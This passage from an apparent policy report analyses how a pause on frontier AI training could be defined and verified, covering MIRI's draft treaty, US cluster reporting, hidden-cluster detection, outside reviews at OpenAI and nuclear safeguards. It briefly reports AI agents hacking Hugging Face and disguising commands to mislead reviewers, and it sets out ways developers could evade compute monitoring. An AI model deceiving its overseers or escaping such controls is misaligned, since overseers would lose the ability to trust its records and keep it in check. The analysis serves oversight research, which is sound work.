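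MIRI set the 10^22 threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Running at full peak speed, sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips the draft would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to reach 10^22 and about two years to reach 10^24. At the 40% of peak speed used in the worked example, reaching 10^24 would take about five years.

The obvious objection is that these limits forbid a lot of harmless work. MIRI concedes that a threshold set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", and it doesn't consider the frontier models of late 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense. The agreement would still stop developers from training new models of that size. A commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the EU's threshold is ten times higher and California's a hundred times higher. The commenter supports the proposal but expected critics to call it politically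 unrealistic for that reason.

Another commenter had the opposite worry, that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which would make any useful limit impractical to enforce. MIRI accepts that its own figure is a bet that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins.

The complaint about harmless work is fairly weak for the example run, because a model finished at 10^26 FLOP would have used a hundred times the limit, and the agreement is meant to stop runs of that size. The complaint is stronger for training to make an existing model safer. In 2026, for instance, OpenAI retrained its long-running model to keep to its instructions. With a limit of 10^23 FLOP, the example developer could add only about 0.16% to the compute already used for its checkpoint, and correcting a serious fault might take more.

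The technical body could grant an exemption. Article IV lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's head considers safe. Exempted runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Corrective training isn't listed but could qualify. The United States or China could veto the exemption, so a developer in either country might need the other country's consent to correct its own model.

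### Other ways to design the limit

The 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute made no exception for runs in progress, but a suspended run could have resumed once the pause, of at least six months, ended. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay until conditions change, which Scher and colleagues expect could take decades. A checkpoint kept that long would probably be worth little to its owner.

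Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty would set a global compute cap by banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. If the cap applies to a system's total compute, earlier training counts toward it, and a developer gains nothing by splitting the remaining training into short runs. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the example checkpoint could not be trained further, but under a cap of 10^26 the developer could resume for a little over nine days. Whether a suspended run could resume would then depend on the cap, not on whether the checkpoint was already "an AI".

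In 2025 Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button", which would restrict access to computing through measures that include limits built into chips. Such a limit would count the operations a chip performs after the limit is in place. Unless the system also recorded a model's history, it would treat the example checkpoint and a new model alike, and the developer could use its whole allowance to continue training weights that had already taken 6.2×10^25 FLOP to train. The limit would also take longer to put into effect than a legal ban, because owners would first have to modify or replace their existing chips.

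## Are idle or repurposable chips covered?

When an owner switches off a cluster, a rule about training runs no longer applies, even if the chips could start a run the next morning. A rule about capacity still covers the cluster because the chips' maximum performance hasn't changed.

The laws now in force take the first approach. The US rule proposed in 2024 would have added a duty based on capacity, and the example developer's cluster was large enough to trigger it. MIRI's draft agreement covers sets of chips thousands of times smaller and keeps them under supervision until their owner can prove they have been destroyed.

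Owning chips does not by itself trigger the duties that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 place on AI developers, and the same appears to be true of New York's law, judging by published summaries. A company could therefore install many new chips during a pause without taking on any of these duties, as long as it had no plan to train a large model on them. But if a developer claimed to have abandoned a training run while buying chips to finish it, the purchase would make it hard to persuade a Californian court that the developer no longer "intends" to pass 10^26 operations.

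### The cluster provision in the US proposal

Under the text in the Federal Register, a US person or company had to notify BIS if it was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large computing cluster, or planned to within six months. The cluster had to meet two tests:

- Data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second connects the machines "transitively". If machine A has such a link to B, and B to C, all three count as connected.
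- The machines have a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, without sparsity.

The example cluster has a theoretical peak of about 1.19×10^20, so it qualifies whether or not it is running, assuming its network is fast enough. It would not qualify if the rule used actual performance, because at 40% of peak it runs at less than half the limit.

The proposal did not specify a number format. The limit is about 101,000 H100s if BIS counts half-precision operations, but about 50,500 if it counts 8-bit operations, because an H100 performs about twice as many of those per second.

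The proposal is less clear about whether a developer had to report a cluster it already owned. "Acquiring", "developing" and "coming into possession" all describe a change. On a literal reading, a company that finished building its cluster two years earlier did not have to report it. But the executive order behind the proposal also covered those who "possess" a large cluster, and BIS used the same word in its commentary. BIS also wrote there that a company would keep filing each quarter for as long as it met the reporting requirements. Steptoe (2024), a law firm, described the proposal as covering entities "acquiring or possessing" large clusters. BIS probably wanted companies to report existing clusters, but a company could have argued that the draft text did not require it.

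If possession counted, the example developer would have had something to report every quarter of a pause, even with its chips idle, so it could never have begun the seven quarterly statements that end the reporting duty. If only acquisition counted, it could have ended that duty while keeping all 120,000 chips.

BIS might also have learned little about the hardware. The executive order asked for each cluster's location and total computing power, but the draft rule's required topics were training, model weights and safety. BIS could have added questions about the cluster. As Steptoe points out, the rule would have let BIS collect information but not order a company to do anything, so BIS could not have told an owner to keep its chips switched off.

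A developer could have avoided the provision by changing its network. Disconnecting about 19,000 of the 120,000 chips would have brought the example cluster just under 10^20. Splitting the cluster into two halves joined only by slower links would also have brought it under, and either half could have finished the suspended run alone in under 19 days. The draft had no rule against splitting. Reconnecting the halves might have counted as "developing" a cluster, but a company with no plan to reconnect them in the next six months would have had nothing to report. Steptoe noted that the proposal covered foreign branches of US companies but did not mention subsidiaries. A US developer might therefore have avoided reporting an idle cluster by leaving it with a foreign subsidiary.

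### MIRI's covered chip cluster

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues closes most of these gaps by setting a very low limit. Its "covered chip cluster" is a set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, or more memory than the 1,280 gigabytes those chips hold. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if any of the following is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The combined bandwidth between separate machines is more than 25 gigabits per second.
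- A network lets them perform workloads together.

Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to count as a covered cluster. The example cluster is 7,500 times the limit, and unplugging its network would not exempt it because the chips would still be in the same place. Moving half of them elsewhere would create two covered clusters. The developer would have to scatter the chips in thousands of small groups to escape the definition, and Article V forbids splitting up a cluster for that purpose.

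The chips' original purpose doesn't matter much either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their notes call for monitoring any set of chips above the limit that "could be configured" to train or run AI. The memory test is meant to make it harder to train one model across many small groups of chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related draft on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, measures only speed.

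### Registering, storing and destroying chips

Article V gives each government 120 days to bring every covered cluster in its territory into a declared facility. By the same deadline it must send the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips, with their locations, types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely.

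After that, a government must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer. The draft from If Anyone Builds It requires only that inspectors have a chance to observe the transfer.

These duties still apply if the owner switches the chips off or declares them scrap. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working chips until the technical body has had their destruction certified. The owner may not destroy them without supervision or sell the parts without permission. These articles create no similar register for checkpoints, so the example developer would have to account for a broken chip more carefully than for its half-trained model.

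Article VII also requires a cluster's owner to power it down if inspectors can't establish that it is free of prohibited training, and inspectors must then keep checking that it stays off. The chips remain on the register, where a cluster that a developer left idle by choice would have the same status as one that inspectors had ordered off.

The 120 days leave a gap at the start, because the example developer could break the training ban and finish its run in about 9 days, possibly before any inspectors arrived. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, in which governments would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. Even 10 days is slightly longer than the example developer needs, but Scher and colleagues expect sites of this size to be very hard to hide, which lowers the risk.

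### Switching chips from other work to training

A developer that pauses training will often use the chips to serve finished models. Switching back to training doesn't usually require new chips. The developer moves its users to other machines or scales back the service, then loads the checkpoint, the training software and the data. Whether the machines can train efficiently depends mainly on their memory and network.

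Serving a model requires memory for its weights and for the requests in progress. Training also requires memory for the proposed change to every parameter and for the optimizer's statistics. If the suspended model has 500 billion parameters, its weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, while a common training setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 8,000 gigabytes in total. A large cluster has far more memory than this, but a small group of serving machines may not.

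The network is usually the bigger obstacle to switching chips from serving to training. Copies of a finished model can answer different users independently, but chips training one model must keep combining their results. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training with current algorithms needs much higher bandwidth than serving. A cluster built for training but temporarily used to run a chatbot could therefore return to training fairly quickly, while one built only for serving might need new networking first. Article VII would let the technical body limit the bandwidth between chips so that they could serve models but not train large ones.

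Reinforcement learning weakens that safeguard. Much of the work is running the model to produce attempts, which is the same kind of computing as serving it to users. Chips with slow links could produce the attempts and send them to a smaller group of chips with fast links, which would update the weights. Inspectors would then need to know what the serving chips were producing and where it went. A company can also move chips between projects within a week, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra.

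**Scientific computers.** Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" as a covered cluster, whatever its owner uses it for. The US proposal would have counted one only if it could exceed 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Article VII offers a way to leave most scientific work unaffected by restricting the number formats a chip can use. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so restricting the shorter formats would slow training much more than simulation. It would also slow scientists who use AI methods. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive monitoring, though Scher and colleagues accept that other owners might find this unfair.

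A developer that rents a cluster from a cloud company arguably never possesses it. Under the US proposal, the cloud company would probably have reported the cluster, with the developer reporting only its training run. If the developer gave up its lease during a pause, the cloud company's reporting duty would not have changed. MIRI's draft makes governments responsible for every covered cluster in their territory, so it matters little who rents the chips.

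The US proposal would have required a company to report a cluster it planned to acquire within six months. A company already building the data centre might have had to report earlier, because it was "developing" a cluster. MIRI's Article VI would keep new AI chips under supervision from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster, including chips in a warehouse that nobody has ever switched on.

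### What a capacity limit prevents

The table shows how long different sets of chips would need at 40% of peak speed, assuming no breakdowns and a model that fits in the chips' memory.

| H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^23 FLOP | Time to finish the example run (3.8×10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored | About 6 months | About 190 years |
| 60,000, half the example cluster | About 70 minutes | Under 19 days |
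| 101,000, about the US reporting limit | About 42 minutes | About 11 days |
| 120,000, the whole example cluster | About 35 minutes | About 9 days |

The US figure was only a threshold for reporting, and a developer just below it could have finished the run almost as quickly as the example developer. Under MIRI's limit, a single unmonitored set of chips would be too small to finish the run in any practical amount of time. About 190 such sets, totaling some 3,000 chips, could in theory finish it in a year if they lost no time communicating. The draft would treat them as a single cluster because they were working together, but someone would have to discover that they were.

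The limit is much weaker against post-training. A developer with a hidden copy of the checkpoint could perform 10^23 FLOP, the most post-training the draft normally allows, in about six months on 16 H100s, without using a covered cluster. The developer would need approval once the run passed 10^22 FLOP, after about 18 days, but inspectors would not be watching those chips. The 16 H100s hold only about a sixth of the memory needed for ordinary training of the 500-billion-parameter model, but the developer could keep some of the data in slower memory or adjust only a small part of the model.

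Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would have to fall at the same rate. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would drop below a single H100 after three years. This is one reason their agreement would restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware.

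### Buying chips during a pause

A pause that covers only training lets companies keep buying chips. Critics of pauses call the result a compute overhang, meaning unused capacity that allows a sudden jump when training resumes. The largest AI site that Epoch AI counted grew about 7.6-fold in the 20 months to May 2026. If the example developer's cluster grew at that rate during a 20-month pause, it would reach about 912,000 H100-equivalents. The developer could then finish the suspended run in about 29 hours, or repeat the whole 10^26 FLOP run in just over three days.

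This doesn't mean the pause would put the developer ahead, since without one it could have bought the same chips and trained on them throughout the 20 months. It might also buy fewer chips during a pause because it couldn't use them for training, although demand for finished models would still give it a reason to expand. The stronger worry is that the developer might go straight to a much larger model after the pause, skipping the intermediate ones and a chance to notice problems while they were small.

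How far the developer could jump ahead after a pause also depends on what it did during the pause. If only the largest runs stopped, the developer could use its new chips to run experiments and improve its methods. If experiments stopped too, it would end the pause with more hardware but would still have to work out how to use it well.

Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's Executive Council cap annual chip production to limit stockpiling. The cap would allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. They worry more about factories than about chips, since AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them. A country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, so sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Chip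 sales between members would normally go ahead. The draft from If Anyone Builds It has no production cap.

A more drastic alternative would be to destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They concede that leaving the chips in place would let a country that broke the agreement move much faster, but they think monitoring can manage that risk while keeping the benefits of existing AI.

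The effect of buying chips during a pause probably depends most on how long the pause lasts. A company can't add much hardware during a two-week pause like OpenAI's. Over several decades, the original chips would wear out or become obsolete, and production capacity would matter more than any stockpile. Purchases are most likely to make a difference in a pause of about one to five years, because a company could install a great deal of hardware in that time and it would still be useful when the pause ended.

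### The cost of monitoring ordinary computing

Complying with the US proposal would have taken companies little time. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. It expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and split among 15, that is about 330 hours each.

MIRI's limit would reach far more owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is too much for almost all individuals but not for universities, hospitals or medium-sized companies. These owners might have to move their servers to a declared facility, accept monitoring and get approval before moving them again. Scher and colleagues do not consider remote use overly burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. The move could be much harder for owners with confidential data or equipment wired to their servers.

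Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They still suggest that the limit might have to fall from 16 to 8.

Most owners near that limit could not carry out anything like the example run. A university with 24 H100s would need more than 120 years to finish it. Raising the limit to 1,000 H100-equivalents would exempt that university. A cluster just under the new limit would still need about three years to finish the run, but that cluster could perform 10^23 FLOP of post-training in three days, or train a new model with 10^24 FLOP in about a month, without inspectors present.

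## Can outsiders confirm that a paused run has stayed paused?

An inspector with access to the building can fairly easily confirm that a known cluster is switched off, but no method available in 2026 can reliably confirm that nobody is training a copy of the checkpoint somewhere else. Outside reviewers worked inside OpenAI that summer, but their published accounts do not mention any check that paused runs had stayed paused.

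A developer that says its run is still suspended could be making any of four claims:

- The chips are off.
- The chips are on but are not training.
- Nobody has trained this checkpoint any further.
- Nobody is training a copy elsewhere.

Evidence for one claim is often irrelevant to the others. Even if the example developer unplugged all 120,000 chips, someone could still be training a copy of its checkpoint at another site.

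### The chips are off

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts (MW) of power. At that rate, the example cluster draws about 120 MW when busy, and the site's electricity meter would show whether that had fallen to almost nothing. Inspectors can also visit the site, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as an established but invasive method.

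A single visit is weak evidence that a run has stayed paused, because the example developer could resume and finish it in about 9 days. Inspectors would have to stay, or leave tamper-proof cameras and power meters behind. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. It is also the most expensive option for the owner, who can't use the chips for anything else. OpenAI could not have claimed a complete shutdown in August 2026, because it moved chips from Astra to other models.

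### The chips are on but not training

Chips that serve a chatbot also draw a lot of power, so a meter reading is weaker evidence here. Scher and colleagues would first establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors could also measure or limit the traffic between chips, which is much heavier in training, or rerun some of the developer's declared work to see whether the results match. Reinforcement learning makes these checks harder because much of it looks like serving a model.

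A chip that securely recorded its own work would give more direct evidence, but this technology is less mature. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, acknowledge that some of their proposed mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite a 2024 estimate that chipmakers would need two to four years to build suitable features into AI chips. Measurements from outside might cover chips without such features, but Koopmanschap and Barten call it an open question whether they would work in every case.

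Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. It relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data that change if any of the data changes. The system would work like this:

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculate hashes of the traffic and send them to an auditor.
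2. The operator stores the traffic itself.
3. The auditor later picks some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the computing and checks that it matches what the operator declared, without showing the auditor the data.

An auditor who checked 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

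This system is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The system depends on someone guarding the building against hidden connections. It would not directly prevent undeclared training inside, but it would make it hard to get the results out unnoticed. During a temporary pause, an operator could therefore still train new weights, keep them in the building, and use them when the pause ended. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding devices to the cables between the chips, which could capture the training itself.

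### This checkpoint has not been trained further

An inspector could also record the stored checkpoint's hash on day 15 and calculate it again months later. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered that file. Hashing is routine and reveals nothing useful about the weights. But a matching hash doesn't show whether someone has continued training from a second copy.

The recorded hash becomes more useful when training resumes. If the rules require the developer to restart from the file with that hash, the developer cannot openly continue from a copy trained in secret. Inspectors could rerun part of the new training to check that it started from the right file. They would have to allow a small margin of error because, as in the *SOLAR* tests, repeating the same training doesn't always give identical numbers.

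Inspectors must also be sure that the developer is showing them the real model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods describes how to test models securely and catch a developer that substitutes a weaker one. MIRI expects simple versions of these methods to be available soon but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments.

### No copy is training elsewhere

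The paused model's weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Measurements at the original site therefore can't rule out that a copy is being trained elsewhere, so outsiders have to question people or search for other clusters.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research. Several would suit a paused run. Inspectors could interview researchers, or require employees from different divisions to sign statements that no banned work is active or planned. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, which makes interviews more practical. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since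 2010. Scher says some of the 28 methods are not ready to use.

Staff may be reluctant to talk to inspectors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn. Two of them believe the company objected to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, inspectors who depend on interviews would need staff to have clear legal protection.

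Technical checks can at least confirm that registered chips have not moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes timing a chip's replies to trusted servers at known locations. A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, because signals can't travel faster than light. The paper describes the method as new but not invasive. The method can't find unregistered chips.

The strengths in the table are inferences from how each method works.

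| Method | Chips off | On but not training | Checkpoint unchanged | No copy elsewhere | Maturity in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Strong | Weak alone | None | Can help find large sites | Available now |
| On-site inspection | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | None beyond the site | Established but invasive |
| Chip-based records | Moderate | Strong if the chips are secure | Moderate | Registered chips only | Mostly not ready |
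| Network limits and recording | Weak | Moderate | Weak | May catch a copy leaving | Recording of all traffic is a design |
| Checkpoint hashes | None | None | Strong for one file | None | Hashing is routine |
| Staff interviews | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Precedents in arms control |
| Whistleblowers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Established in finance |

### How large a hidden cluster could be

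Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems:

- **Preventing escape.** Chips that inspectors already monitor must not break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** New chips must go to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** Someone must find the existing chips that nobody declared.

They sorted the policies in eight earlier proposals, one of which Koopmanschap co-wrote, under these headings. For each problem, they asked whether the available solutions still work as the cluster needed to break the agreement gets smaller. They drew on published figures and earlier studies, and considered only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles.

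They expect the first two problems to remain manageable, because inspectors can shut down a site they know about, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment needed to produce them. Detection of hidden capacity fails first. They estimate that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if no one is actively concealing them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

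Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones, largely because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but typically has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only about 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out in satellite images. A site a tenth of the size can use air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. In an earlier test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that.

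Ownership records provide a second check. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which is a very loose upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is based on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively concealing them.

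A cluster at the 10,000 limit could finish the example run in about 112 days. At 40% of peak speed, it performs about 3.4×10^23 FLOP a day, and finishing from the checkpoint takes a little over 3.8×10^25 more. This estimate holds if the smaller cluster achieves the same share of peak speed, has enough memory for the model and never breaks down, and if its owner has the complete checkpoint. Starting from nothing would take about 292 days, so the checkpoint saves about six months.

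*Is a pause enforceable?*, a short post about the paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the number of chips a run needs depends on how long its owner will wait. A cluster of 5,000 could finish the example run in about 225 days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 could do only about an eighth of the remaining work during a two-week pause like OpenAI's, but it could finish the run several times over during a pause of several years. A detection limit of 10,000 would be too high to protect an agreement that long.

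### Divided and undeclared runs

A developer might split a large training run into jobs that each fall below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could probably detect this, mostly from records they already keep. These records show how many chips a customer reserved, for how long, and how much data the machines exchanged. They also propose that cloud companies verify customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using codes instead of names to protect privacy.

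The method first classifies each job as training, potentially training or not training, based on its total compute, speed and network use. It then adds up related jobs and flags the customer for inspection if the total is too high. Seferis and Fist would rather investigate some jobs unnecessarily than miss a training run, so where the legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP, they suggest examining jobs from 10^24 FLOP. The example cluster would reach that lower figure in just under six hours.

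The researchers tested the method by reasoning through scenarios, not by trying it on real workloads, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs and that governments will let those companies share reports across borders. They claim only that detection would force the developer of a hidden run to take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date, not that it would make such a run impossible. They concede that the method could fail if developers learned to train large models in parts that hardly communicate, which nobody had shown to work at the frontier.

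The method would also be hard to use with a very low limit. If MIRI's 10^22 FLOP threshold had the same hundredfold margin, cloud companies would have to examine every job above 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about three days. A developer that owns its data centres would have to supply the same records itself, and someone would have to check them.

The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses three methods for checking declared and undeclared runs: comparing different measurements of the same run, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large clusters. The comparison needs figures from the developer, so it works only for declared runs, and an authority must rely on the other two methods for undeclared ones. In a comparison, the authority would investigate if the compute estimate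 based on hardware disagreed with the one based on the model's size and data. But the two estimates often differ by enough to hide a few extra days of training on the example checkpoint.

### What outside reviewers saw at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research carried out two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The first dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that its agents had posted to one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

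OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the reviewers concentrated on the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only that week, 7 to 13 July. The review period ended a week before OpenAI began restricting training, and the reviewers did not examine the company's planned remedies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes their work as an assessment of model behaviour.

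In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, AI agents had disguised some of their actions by making one command look like another. All the cases METR saw were small, but they suggest that inspectors who rely on a developer's records should compare software logs with something an agent can't edit, such as readings from a separate power meter.

The second review ran from 21 July to 11 August, while OpenAI was restricting training. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on site with an escort, using OpenAI devices that never left the building. They were therefore well placed to ask which runs had stopped, but they were reviewing the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. They published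 only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for investigations that go further, in which reviewers would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. Reviewers would need training records to do this, and those records could also help to confirm a pause.

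On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place evaluators inside the company. The evaluators can receive checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires, and Goodfire will work on monitoring training runs. This is much closer to the access needed to check a pause, but confirming that a stopped run has stayed stopped is not among the published aims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

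Anthropic has proposed letting evaluators observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms doing this work should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

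### Secrecy and security

AI companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to their rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two safeguards under discussion. Employees would watch the evaluators work, and evaluators could not work at two companies at once. OpenAI's rule that devices stay in the building serves the same purpose.

Publication terms have been harder to settle. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because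 it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Governments have a more serious objection, which is that inspections could leak sensitive information. Under MIRI's draft agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would enter each other's data centres, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The system Cankaya and colleagues propose is partly an answer to this. The auditor would receive only hashes, the operator could check everything the devices sent, and neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. But the operator would still have to send selected data to the secure facility, and both governments would have to trust that facility's security.

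These objections are weaker for a pause than for a full safety evaluation, because inspectors can confirm much of a pause without learning how the model works. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from a power reading or a checkpoint hash. Companies could therefore reasonably keep their training methods secret while letting inspectors meter a cluster and record the hash of a stored checkpoint. The secrecy objections are stronger once the chips are running other work, because inspectors then need to know what that work is.

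## How have arms control and research pauses defined inactivity?

Nuclear inspectors have dealt for decades with facilities that shut down but might restart. A closed plant remains subject to inspection until they determine that its essential equipment has been removed or disabled. Other pauses have relied on looser wording. Iran promised in 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment, without settling whether its workshops could keep making centrifuge parts. A second agreement in 2004 listed the activities that had to stop. This resolved most of the dispute over what the suspension covered, but Iran still restarted some of the work in 2005.

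### Nuclear plants that have closed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 1997 it published a model text, the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors more information and access than earlier agreements did. At the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 countries, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

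Article 18 of the IAEA's model text defines two kinds of inactive facility:

- **Closed-down:** operations have stopped and the nuclear material has gone, but the essential equipment is still there.
- **Decommissioned:** the operator has also removed the essential structures and equipment, or made them inoperable. The facility doesn't store nuclear material and can no longer "handle, process or utilize" it.

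A plant that has stopped operating but still holds its fuel meets neither definition. *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists an earlier phase, permanent shutdown. *Safeguards for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Facilities* distinguishes closed plants that could go back into operation from those whose operators have begun removing equipment.

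A closed-down plant still counts as part of a declared site. The government must describe every building there and, by 15 May each year, update the description or report that nothing has changed. Inspectors can ask to see any place on the site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. Governments must also declare their general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the authorities have approved them. The AI reporting rule that the US proposed in 2024 covered plans only six months ahead.

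More than 200 nuclear facilities had permanently stopped operating by March 2023, according to Wagman's *Applying Nuclear Safeguards During Decommissioning* (2023). The IAEA treats a facility as decommissioned and ends routine inspections only after confirming that the nuclear material has moved to a known location and that the essential equipment is gone or no longer works. It can still visit afterward to confirm the facility's status. A nuclear plant's owner can't end inspections just by filing reports, but under the US proposal, an AI developer could have ended its reporting duty with seven quarterly statements that it had nothing to report.

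The table applies these categories loosely to AI, with the checkpoint as the nuclear material and the cluster as the essential equipment.

| Status | What remains | Inspection | Nearest AI equivalent (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently shut down | Nuclear material and equipment | Routine inspections continue | Suspended run, or abandoned run with its checkpoint kept |
| Closed-down | Equipment | Yearly declarations and visits continue | Every copy of the checkpoint deleted, cluster intact |
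| Decommissioned | Nothing that can handle nuclear material | Routine inspections end; visits to confirm the status remain possible | Every copy deleted, and cluster dismantled or unable to train |

On day 16, the example developer would be in the first row. Its intentions would not matter, because Article 18 describes the condition of the plant, not the owner's plans. Under California's law, however, the developer could stop meeting the definition by dropping its plan to finish the run.

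The definition depends on which equipment is essential. In the EU, nuclear operators help to decide this for each plant by supplying an "installation-specific list of essential equipment", as the European Commission's nuclear safeguards regulation calls it. Operators and inspectors can then discuss the list before dismantling begins, which leaves less to dispute when an operator claims to have finished.

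### Iran's suspension of enrichment

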